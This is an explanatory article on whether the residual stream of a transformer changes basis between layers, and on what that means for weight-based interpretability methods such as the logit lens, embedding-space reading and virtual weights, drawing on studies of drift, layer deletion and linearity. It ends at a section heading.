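# Does a change of basis between layers undermine weight-based interpretability of transformers?

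## What does reading a transformer's weights assume about its layers?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current AI assistants are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, but nobody can tell what it has learned by looking at a raw table of those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computation inside the model. They often run the model on example texts and inspect the activations, the intermediate numbers that each text produces. Weight-based interpretability uses only the weights.

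A transformer is a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, that pass information to one another through a shared vector. Anyone who compares weights from layer 3 with weights from layer 20 must assume that a given direction in that vector carries the same information at both layers.

### The shared vector and the parts that use it

At each token position the model keeps one vector, a list of d numbers known as the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768; in very large models it can exceed ten thousand. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector h_0, which depends on the token at that position. Every layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it:

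h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here F_l is everything layer l contributes. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

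Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that do the reading and writing, and they move information between token positions. Each head has four weight matrices, which Elhage and colleagues group into two products. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, turns the vectors at two positions into a score for how much one position should attend to the other. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head carries over from the attended position and in which direction it writes the result.

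The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Without its constant offsets, it computes W_out σ(W_in h), where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number individually. Each neuron has one row of W_in and the matching column of W_out, which Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, calls the read row and the write column. The read row determines which stream vectors activate the neuron, and the write column is what the neuron adds to the stream when active.

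A transformer normalises the vector before each component and again at the very end. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the average of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, does not subtract the average and just rescales the vector to a standard length. Most formulas in this field omit normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual justification in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: the gains and offsets fold into the next weight matrix, leaving one scaling factor per position. That factor depends on the input, so a method that uses only weights has to drop it.

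After the last layer L, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried the same formula on vectors from the middle of the network. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named the technique the logit lens:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(h_l)

The logit lens worked surprisingly well on GPT-2. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, but the guesses gradually improved until they matched the model's final answer, often well before the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain that the true output is W_U applied to the normalised sum of h_l and all later updates, so the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

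### Reading weights without inputs

The logit lens needs a running model because it multiplies activations by the unembedding matrix, but the same matrix can also be multiplied with weights. Embedding-space reading multiplies a weight vector, such as a neuron's write column, by the unembedding matrix and takes the top-scoring tokens as the vector's meaning. A virtual weight is the product of a later component's input weights with an earlier component's output weights, and its size is used to measure how directly the earlier component feeds the later one.

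Reading weights is appealing because they are the same for every text, whereas activations only give a researcher information about the texts somebody tried. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one, and that some safety guarantees must hold beyond the inputs anyone has evaluated. The main alternative to reading weights is to train an explainer on the model's activations, but Oskin objects that the explainer is a second model, which researchers must understand before it can help with the first.

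There is also some evidence that weights can reveal connections the model uses. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared connections read from weights with the connections active on one prompt, "The team completed all". Several of the strongest weight connections between features (internal units that each stand for something nameable) appeared in both. But for one feature in layer 20, the vocabulary tokens with the strongest weight connections were misleading. They were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with when the feature activates. A feature two layers earlier drove it, and that connection was clearly visible in the weights.

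People who use these methods already accept that reading weights this way is not equally valid at every layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) studies neurons in two layers per model (4 and 18 in a Gemma model, 18 and 22 in a Llama model), selected for their alignment with the vocabulary, which is a sensible precaution.

### What it means to change basis

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Early layers record "this text is French" along the horizontal axis and "the subject is plural" along the vertical one, so the vector (2, 1) means strongly French and mildly plural. This pair of directions is a basis, in effect a convention for what each direction means. Suppose later layers use the same convention rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, with French pointing up and plural pointing left. The same information is now the vector (−1, 2), which a reader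 using the old convention would take to mean not French and very plural. The rotation loses no information, since it preserves all lengths and angles, and anyone who knows the rotation can undo it.

Smaller turns do less harm. After a turn of 30 degrees, a French signal of strength 1 still registers as 0.87 on the old French axis, although 0.5 of it now leaks into the plural reading. After 60 degrees the two numbers have changed places, and after 90 the old axis registers nothing. A convention that shifts a little at every layer could therefore leave neighbouring layers comparable and distant ones not. (In hundreds of dimensions, successive turns need not lie in the same plane, so their angles do not simply add up.)

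Rotating the stream is harmless if the same rotation is applied to the whole model. Let Q be any rotation of the stream. Suppose we multiply the embedding and every output matrix by Q, so that everything the model writes to the stream is rotated, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the reverse rotation Qᵀ. A neuron that used to compute W_in h now computes W_in Qᵀ Q h, which is the same number because Qᵀ Q cancels. Its output is rotated in the same way as the rest of the stream. The unembedding matrix is also multiplied by Qᵀ, so the logits are the same as before.

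The argument requires the normalisation to commute with rotations. RMSNorm without gains does, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Gains scale each coordinate separately, so they must first be absorbed into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm does not commute with arbitrary rotations because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the average singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) show how to absorb the averaging and the gains into neighbouring matrices. This turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model, for which they prove the invariance.

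Separate training runs appear to arrive at different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A dictionary of features trained on one copy fails outright on another, but a single fitted rotation restores most of its accuracy. This doesn't undermine weight-based methods applied within one model, because embedding-space reading and virtual weights both multiply weights that write to the stream by weights that read from it, and Q and Qᵀ cancel in every such product. The methods need the whole model to use the same basis, but it doesn't matter which one.

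### Why one layer cannot change basis for free

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, states that the cancellation works only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share the same rotation. Suppose a model used one basis up to layer l and a rotated one afterwards. A layer would then have to turn h_l into Q h_l. The skip connection, which is the "h_l +" in the update rule, copies h_l forward unchanged, so the layer would have to add the entire difference, (Q − I) h_l, along with any useful update.

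In the two-dimensional example, turning (2, 1) into (−1, 2) means adding (−3, 1), which is longer than the original vector. To rotate a vector by an angle θ, a layer must add a vector 2 sin(θ/2) times as long, which is about half the original length for 30 degrees and 1.4 times for a right angle. The layer cannot do this exactly, because the added vector must match the original's length, which normalisation removes before the layer receives it.

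Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this obstacle when they tried to compress models by deleting the least used directions of the residual stream. They had planned to expose those directions with a single rotation, but found that "the signals at different blocks of the network were not aligned", so each block needed its own. To preserve the model's function, they had to insert a new matrix into every skip connection to convert from one block's rotation to the next, because an ordinary transformer has no matrix there that could absorb the conversion.

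Nostalgebraist anticipated the question in *interpreting GPT* (2020) by imagining a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does but rotates the vector at every layer. The logit lens would fail completely on this model. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real models don't behave this way. The skip connection makes "change nothing" the easiest thing to learn, which tends to keep the layers in one basis unless there is some reason to switch. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

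These reasons make an abrupt change of basis unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a gradual one. A layer may also rotate the stream without the rotation serving any purpose. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, approximates a layer's write by a matrix A times the incoming vector h, so the outgoing vector is roughly (I + A)h. The matrix I + A splits into a stretch and a rotation, and the rotation vanishes only if A is symmetric (setting aside the effects of very large writes). The architecture doesn't make A symmetric, because the weights that read and the weights that write are separate matrices. In Oskin's models, A was about as asymmetric as a random matrix, and the directions that stood for concepts turned by about 29 degrees per layer. By the formula above, a turn of that size takes a write half as long as the vector it turns, so these models do make the large writes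 that rotation requires. The models are small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, so the 29-degree figure may not carry over to large ones.

### Changes that go by the name of drift

Vectors from different layers can fail to match for several reasons. The literature tends to call all of them drift, but they have very different consequences for someone reading weights.

The mildest change between layers is one of scale. The residual-stream vector gets longer as layers add to it, so *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) discards length before comparing layers to keep its readings from merely reflecting depth. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits each update into a part parallel to the existing vector and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part only changes the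 vector's length, or flips the vector if that part is large and negative. Lengthening the vector doesn't change what any direction means, but a write of fixed size has less relative effect on a longer vector.

A shift in the average causes a little more trouble. Belrose and colleagues note that the updates a layer writes may be far from zero on average, and that later layers may rely on this constant contribution. The logit lens omits it, so the unembedding matrix receives a kind of vector it never normally receives. Adding the missing constant corrects this without a rotation.

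A few very large coordinates can also produce the appearance of drift. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate any comparison between the layers before and after. Once Belrose and colleagues removed them, the remaining change with depth was gradual. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* shows how outliers can affect a readout. It tested a relative of the logit lens, keeping only the largest values. The method seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them generic filler. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that some axes of the stream are special in practice, although the rotation argument implies that none should be and that such outliers should not exist. It provisionally attributes the special axes to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate.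 Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting one outlier coordinate badly damaged a model's performance, so the outliers are not mere noise.

Re-encoding, the case from the two-dimensional picture, keeps the information but changes the direction that carries it. Only this is basis drift in the strict sense. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) follows the vectors for mathematical concepts through four models and finds that a concept's vectors at two adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. The vectors move together, so the similarities among the concepts hardly change. Made-up control concepts drift at the same rate, which means the drift is a property of the residual stream rather than of mathematical concepts. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts,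 predicts the vectors for the rest. Across four layers, its predictions reach a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for assuming that nothing moved. The vectors at every layer came from the same texts, so shared sampling noise may inflate these numbers somewhat.

Replacement looks similar from outside, but old information leaves the stream and new information takes its place. Information persists by default, as Elhage and colleagues stress, but a later layer can delete it by writing its negative. They saw hints of this "memory management" in neurons whose read and write weights point in nearly opposite directions. The current token is the obvious candidate for deletion, since a model has to predict the next token rather than repeat the current one. Nostalgebraist's first plots seemed to show it vanishing after a single layer, but a later addition to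 the post showed that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of some 50,000. In one text, the rare word "plasma", which the model would need to copy later, survived strikingly well. According to Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass*, the bottom two layers erase the token from the directions that stand for tokens and store it in others. This looks like replacement through the logit lens, but it is re-encoding for any component that reads the new directions.

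A single model can show several of these changes at once, so the answer depends on what one measures. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* estimates a rotation from ordinary text that explains the layer-to-layer movement of concept directions very well (an R² of 0.93, against 0.76 for assuming no movement). But across layers 1 to 6 of the same models, the best rotation of the whole stream explains only a third of the change. The stream grows by a factor of 1.59 over those layers, and 81% of the resulting state is new. The old content rotates almost rigidly while the layers add much new content. A low similarity between two layers' vectors is therefore weak evidence that directions have changed their meaning, because new content alone would lower it.

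### The worry

If directions do turn, both weight-based methods can give wrong results. Embedding-space reading multiplies an early layer's weights by a matrix that fits the last layer, and a virtual weight multiplies an early layer's output by a later layer's input as if directions stayed the same between them. The error would be hard to notice. Oskin scored connections between components in the middle of a network. With the writing side expressed through the unembedding matrix and the reading side in its own layer's terms, the correlation was −0.02, which would look like no connection. With both sides expressed in the reading layer's terms, the correlation for the same connections was +0.28.

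LessWrong user William_S raised the general worry that vectors from different layers "aren't directly comparable" in a short note written after talking with Logan Riggs, who had worked on the tuned lens. The tuned lens applies a learned linear map and offset for each layer before the logit lens, and the success of these maps suggests that the residual stream undergoes linear transformations between layers. William_S wrote that this would interfere with the embedding-space view of neurons and with virtual weights between neurons in different layers, and suggested using the tuned lens's maps to translate vectors from one layer to another before multiplying them.

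Such a map could undo a rescaling, a shift or a rotation, but it could not restore information that a layer had deleted. William_S argued that a proper translation would also require maps trained in the other direction, to recover the input token from each layer, because the tuned lens learns only what it needs to predict the output token.

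## How much does the representation change from layer to layer?

Most layers of a transformer change the residual stream only a little, but the small changes add up over many layers. The first layer and the last few change it much more. Several kinds of measurement support these findings, but they are less useful for determining how much of the change is basis drift, because nearly all of them are also affected by information that layers add or delete.

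### Drift in the covariance

Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each coordinate of its vectors varies from token to token, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Two such matrices, A and B, have the similarity

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. This is the ordinary cosine, applied to matrices instead of vectors. It ignores some of the milder changes that can pass for drift. Computing a covariance matrix removes the average, so a shift in the average has no effect, and dividing by the norms cancels any overall rescaling.

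The similarity measure is sensitive to outliers, so the two large coordinates that enter Pythia 12B at layer 4 dominate the comparison. For example, suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the next layer is identical except that one coordinate's variance is 1,000. The similarity between the two layers is only 0.06. If both layers had the outlier, their similarity would be above 0.99 almost regardless of how the other coordinates changed.

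Without those two, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. But the covariance often changed sharply at the last layer, whose vectors the unembedding matrix fits.

The covariance can drift without the stream rotating. In the two-dimensional stream, suppose the French coordinate has a variance of 4 and the plural coordinate a variance of 1. Turning the convention by 90 degrees swaps the two variances, and the similarity drops to 0.47. The same drop occurs if the convention stays fixed while later layers delete some of the information about French and add more about plurals. A rotation can also leave the covariance matrix unchanged. This happens if both coordinates have the same variance and vary independently, so the similarity stays at 1 even though every direction has changed its meaning.

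Covariance also gives the most weight to the directions that vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on. Salfati (2026) found in *Variance Is Not Importance* that after block 3 of GPT-2, two directions out of 768 carry 90% of the residual stream's variance. Keeping only the 64 highest-variance directions through the middle of the network preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 524. Guda reported in a 2026 LessWrong post that the unembedding direction of the predicted token lies 84–87 degrees from the highest-variance axes. Any two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this is less striking than it sounds, but it does suggest that the directions behind a prediction could turn a good deal with little effect on the covariance.

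### Using one layer's translator on another

Another test by Belrose and colleagues depends less on variance. They trained the tuned lens's map for each layer, which they call a translator, to match the model's final output. They then applied the translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B to the vectors of another and measured the rise in prediction error, which they call the transfer penalty. Penalties were low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers, so what the translators correct changes only slowly from layer to layer.

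The more similar two layers' covariance matrices were, the lower the transfer penalty tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Both quantities depend on how far apart the two layers are, and any two measures that change steadily with distance will be correlated, so we can't conclude from this correlation that the drift in covariance causes the penalty.

Unlike covariance similarity, which is symmetric by definition, the transfer penalties were asymmetric. Translators did worse when moved from a layer with the two outlier coordinates to layers without them than when moved in the opposite direction. A pure rotation would not obviously cause this difference, so the outliers probably account for part of the penalty.

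New content can also cause a penalty. The translator for layer 5 has to approximate the average effect of everything the model computes after layer 5. By layer 20 the model has already done much of that computation, so the translator would be wrong there even if every direction had kept its meaning.

### Deleting and reordering layers

If every layer used its own basis, removing one layer would leave the next with vectors in the wrong basis for its weights. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B by replacing each of its 32 layers, one at a time, with the identity, which passes the residual stream through unchanged. The first layer was crucial, but removing any other layer barely affected the model's predictions.

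Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped adjacent layers. Without any retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy. Tampering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and in some models so was swapping the last two. (The GPT-2 models mostly survived that swap.)

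Lad and colleagues interpret the first layer as an extension of the embedding that moves vectors from the embedding's basis to the one the rest of the network uses. That would be basis drift in the strict sense, and it fits Oskin's observation that the bottom layers of a small model move the current token into new directions. Deleting the first layer can't establish this on its own, though, because the deletion removes both any change of basis and the information that layer would have added, and either loss could ruin the output.

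Deleting a single layer is a weak test of drift in the rest of the network too. It removes only one update from the next layer's input, and if each update is small, the next layer will still work whether or not the updates are slowly rotating the residual stream. The test would miss a rotation of a few degrees per layer, even though it would add up to a large rotation over twenty layers.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested longer distances. They worked mainly on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They rearranged the middle layers without retraining the rearranged stack, though the standard BERT evaluation includes a short fine-tuning step. Skipping a block of middle layers made performance decline gradually. Running the block in reverse order did less damage than skipping it, and running it in random order did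 less still. Replacing the whole block with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage.

The model did worse when the block was skipped than when it was reversed, which suggests that directions do not completely change their meaning between these layers. In a reversed block, a layer from late in the network receives vectors that have been through only the early layers, and it sends its output to layers that normally come before it. If the directions had completely changed their meaning in between, its weights would respond to the wrong features and write noise into the stream, and the model would do better without it. The middle layers are still not interchangeable, since repeating the centre layer failed. They do different things to vectors in a largely common form.

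These results still leave room for a fair amount of rotation. A direction rotated by 60 degrees keeps half its original signal, which might be enough for a misplaced layer to do more good than harm. Under most of the rearrangements, performance fell furthest on science questions (the ARC benchmark) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. Order can matter because one layer needs another's result as input, so the losses aren't necessarily a sign of drift.

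Sun and colleagues also measured the average cosine between the model's vectors at different layers. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the layers fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle group, and the last one or two layers. Rescaling the vectors doesn't change their cosine, but shifting their average, rotating them or adding new content does, and a few outlier coordinates can keep it high. The groups are more convincing because they match the results of skipping layers. Lad and colleagues found similar blocks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), but rotation doesn't change a CKA score. CKA can therefore show what Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, call similarity (a shared geometry), but not the alignment (shared coordinates) that reading weights requires.

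### How large is one step?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map can predict one layer's vectors from those of the layer before. They subtract the average from both sets of vectors, X and Y, scale each set to a total length of 1, and compute

linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means that some matrix A predicts the later vectors perfectly. All the models they tested, including members of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families, scored close to 1, typically about 0.99. They call this Procrustes similarity, a name usually reserved for the best fit by a rotation, but their version allows any matrix. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the basis changes. It could be near 1 whether the stream doesn't change, turns by 90 degrees at every layer, or loses some of its directions altogether.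 A score near 1 does suggest that a linear translator between neighbouring layers could work.

Even that conclusion needs care, because the skip connection guarantees much of the score. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream, the identity matrix scores about 0.99 even when the update is completely unpredictable. Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute their result partly to the updates being small relative to the stream. When they tested how well a linear map predicts the update alone, the scores fell significantly.

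Like the covariance comparison, the score is biased towards high-variance directions. If 64 directions hold 99% of the variance, as Salfati found in GPT-2, a linear fit could score 0.99 while missing the other 704. This may help explain how adjacent layers can have near-identical vectors even though the concept directions discussed earlier turned by about 27 degrees per layer. The high-variance part of the stream can change very little while weaker directions, which may carry the concepts a researcher cares about, rotate.

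How linear an update is also limits how much of it can be re-encoding. Re-encoding is a linear operation that expresses what is already in the vector in other directions, so the part of an update that no linear map can predict from the vector at the same position must be something else, usually new content. In Mistral 7B, Salfati found that a linear map explained 17% of the first block's update, 58% at block 15 and 93% at the last block. Replacing the last block with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71. Together with the sharp change in covariance at the end of other models, this hints that a last layer may largely convert existing information into the form the unembedding matrix requires.

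This is only a hint, because Salfati fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens, which is few for a model with 4,096 dimensions, so they may have partly fitted noise. For GPT-2, Salfati reports about 95% at every depth, whereas *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports values from 99.6% at block 2 to 22% at block 8. Salfati measured whole blocks and didn't subtract the average, so a large constant output would raise the linearity figure, while the 2026 paper measured only the MLPs. The 2026 paper found no general trend with depth, and the blocks that were linear in GPT-2 differed from those in a Pythia model of the same size. It also found that training a linear map step by step, instead of solving for the best one directly, could badly understate how linear a block is, because GPT-2's outliers make the training problem so ill-conditioned that the optimiser fails to reach the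 best map.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) found that the updates also grew with depth in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The growth was steady at first and then sharp in the final layers, up to tenfold. Throughout the network, the updates were nearly perpendicular to the vector they were added to. A perpendicular update a tenth as long as the vector turns it by about 6 degrees and barely lengthens it, while one as long as the vector turns it by 45 degrees.

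The residual stream vector can rotate without a change of basis. If perpendicular updates double its length over several layers, the cosine between the old and new vectors falls to 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Yet the old information may still lie in exactly the same directions, with new information added alongside it.

Some of the turning between layers may also be unnecessary. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models, of 150 and 650 million parameters, with an added penalty that pulls each token's vectors at adjacent layers towards the same direction. Average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller model and from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger one. Unexpectedly, the penalty also made the layers less linear, so bringing neighbouring vectors closer together did not make the computation simpler. It is an open question whether large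 models could also work with less turning.

### Corrections that grow with depth

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, provides evidence from more recent models. The experiments cover Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For every layer, Nadaf trained a simple translator to bring the layer's vectors as close as possible to those of the final layer:

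T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

The symbol ⊙ means that the translator multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and b is the offset it adds. The score is the percentage by which the translator reduces the squared distance to the final layer's vectors, compared with leaving the vectors unchanged.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Correlation of reduction with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | 11.4% | +0.90 |
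| Llama-3.1 instruct | 10.2% | +0.87 |
| Mistral base | 23.3% | +0.89 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.5% | +0.91 |
| Gemma-2 base | 3.4% | +0.75 |
| Gemma-2 instruct | 2.3% | +0.61 |

In all six models, later layers benefited more from correction. Nadaf considers this consistent with a stream that gradually rotates from the embedding's frame towards the unembedding's. But the data don't show a rotation, because a translator that treats each coordinate separately cannot rotate anything, as Nadaf notes in calling the test conservative. The trend is also the opposite of what this interpretation predicts, since a stream rotating towards the unembedding's frame should need less correction in later layers.

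A more likely explanation is that the reductions are percentages of a distance that shrinks in later layers. For example, rescaling and an offset might remove 5 from an early layer's squared distance of 100 to the final layer, and 3 from a late layer's squared distance of 10. The reduction rises from 5% to 30%, although both the correction and the remaining distance are smaller. On this reading, early layers differ from the last one mostly in ways that scaling and shifting can't repair, such as rotation and missing content, while scale and offset account for a larger share of the remaining difference in late layers.

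The Gemma results support this. Nadaf interprets Gemma's small corrections as a sign that its intermediate vectors are already close to the unembedding's frame. If so, the logit lens should work unusually well on them. But Nadaf also measured how often the logit lens places the correct answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens, averaged over tasks and layers. The rate was lowest for the Gemma base model, at 2.2%, and highest of the six for the Mistral base model, at 5.7%, even though Mistral's corrections were much larger. Gemma's vectors may differ from the final ones in ways this translator can't express.

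### Why early readings are worse

The logit lens usually gives its worst predictions in the early layers, where Nadaf found the smallest corrections. These results are consistent because they concern different quantities. The distance between the stream and its final state determines how badly the logit lens does, and it is largest at the start of the network. Nadaf measured how much of that distance a particular correction can remove. A third quantity, how much one layer changes the stream, is largest at the two ends of the network.

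Much of the distance at the start reflects computation the model hasn't done yet. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded every layer of Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. This model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that still represents the input token decodes to that token. Vectors in the early layers mostly decoded to the input token, and they became closer to the next token than to the input only around layer 17 of 26. In one example, the vector at the word "into" decoded to "into" in the earliest layers and to plausible next words such as "its" from layer 21. Someone looking for a prediction would count the early layers as failures, although the unembedding matrix correctly decoded the information they held. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens often returned the input token in more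 than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M.

In between, the decoded tokens made no sense. At layers 7 to 9 of Gemma-2-2B, the vector at "into" decoded to "AnchorStyles", a term from programming. The information in these layers could lie in directions the unembedding matrix doesn't fit, or it could be of a kind that no single word expresses. Lad and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens's predictions were still very uncertain. A word's meaning is useful for prediction, but a change of basis would not turn that meaning into a prediction.

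Missing content is only part of the explanation. Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned-lens translators for all their models and compared them with the plain logit lens. In the middle layers, the unembedding matrix identified the model's eventual top token at up to about 56% of positions with the translators, and at 3–10% without them. A linear map could therefore extract information that predicts the output long before the unembedding matrix could decode it directly. The translators also succeeded at roughly 20–33% of positions in the first layer, but this is weaker evidence, because a linear map that receives the current token can learn which words commonly follow it even if the model has not yet predicted anything.

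Lombardo and colleagues also use the translators to track where this information lies. They write each translator's matrix as I + A, where I leaves the vector unchanged, and call the subspace spanned by the stream directions on which A acts most strongly the layer's readout subspace. To compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers, they average the cosines of the principal angles, which are the angles between best-matching pairs of directions, one from each subspace. An average of 1 means the subspaces coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

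In all eight models this similarity rose over the first fifth of the layers, stayed roughly level for the next three fifths and fell over the last fifth. The readout subspace therefore changes quickly at first, then more slowly, then quickly again. Over the last fifth, the plain logit lens improved from 3–10% to 30–50%. This is probably the best evidence in current models that late layers move predictive information into new directions as well as adding to it.

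The measure also can't detect rescaling, offsets, or a rotation inside the subspace, even though such a rotation would change what each direction means. Some similarity is expected by chance, since two random subspaces that each take up 15% of the dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.39. A translator's matrix reflects both the form of the information and the computation still to come, so a change in the subspace could partly reflect a change in content rather than form. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions on the models that might separate the two.

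In deeper models the middle phase was longer, while the first and last took up a nearly constant number of layers. A virtual weight between two layers in the middle phase crosses only layers where the representation is fairly stable, although small changes can still add up. Such pairs are a minority, since a phase that covers three fifths of the layers contains only about a third of all pairs. By contrast, embedding-space reading always compares a layer with the unembedding matrix, so for any layer before the final phase, the comparison crosses the layers where the readout directions change fastest.

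## How are weights read as lists of words, and where does that fail?

Embedding-space reading began with the write columns of MLP neurons. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They multiplied each write column by the unembedding matrix and took the top-scoring token as the neuron's prediction, then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, still low but thousands of times better than guessing.

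They admitted that it was naive to assume one embedding space for all layers, and suggested that the lower layers might use a different one. Their test can't confirm this, because an early neuron may write information for later layers to use instead of a prediction. The texts that activated early neurons mostly shared surface patterns, such as the same last word.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) found that individual write columns often promote a recognisable concept. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the reading to all the attention and MLP weights.

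### From inner products to word lists

Let E be the embedding matrix, with d rows and one column for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so its unembedding matrix is Eᵀ. Without its normalisation, the logit lens maps a stream vector h to Eᵀh, which contains one score per token. Dar and colleagues treat these scores as h expressed in vocabulary terms.

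Their derivation inserts a matrix that changes nothing. V is much larger than d (about 50,000 against 1,024 in GPT-2 medium), so E has a right inverse, a V × d matrix E' for which E E' = I. How strongly a neuron responds depends on the inner product of its read row k with h, and

kᵀh = kᵀ(E E')ᵀh = (E'k)ᵀ(Eᵀh)

The left side multiplies two vectors of d numbers, and the right side gets the same result from two vectors of V numbers. If Eᵀh is a meaningful list of tokens, then E'k should be one too, since it gives the weight of each token's score in activating the neuron.

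A write column v needs no inverse, because the neuron adds v to the stream and so adds Eᵀv to the stream's token scores. An attention head's OV matrix turns h into W_OV h, and the same insertion gives a V × V table whose entries measure how strongly attending to one token promotes another. The QK matrix becomes a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token.

| Weights | Use of the stream | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
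|---|---|---|---|
| MLP write column v | writes | Eᵀv | Eᵀv |
| MLP read row k | reads | E'k | Eᵀk |
| OV matrix | reads and writes | Eᵀ W_OV E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_OV E |
| QK matrix | reads at two positions | E' W_QK E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E |

In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E' with Eᵀ, which is not a right inverse. They do this because nobody can read 50,000 scores. A reading keeps only the top tokens, so an exact inverse is of little use if it spreads its information thinly over all the others. The pseudo-inverse, the standard exact choice, has this problem. For pairs of random vectors, they kept the 1,000 strongest entries of each projection and compared the product of the shortened lists with the true inner product. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse did better with much longer lists, and in GPT-2 large it was usually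 better but erratic.

The replacement also changes what the list means. E'k is an exact rewriting of k, whereas Eᵀk only measures how well k matches each token's embedding. Dar and colleagues justify using Eᵀk separately, by treating a read row as a detector. Testing the row on every token's embedding shows which tokens it detects.

### Where the shared basis comes in

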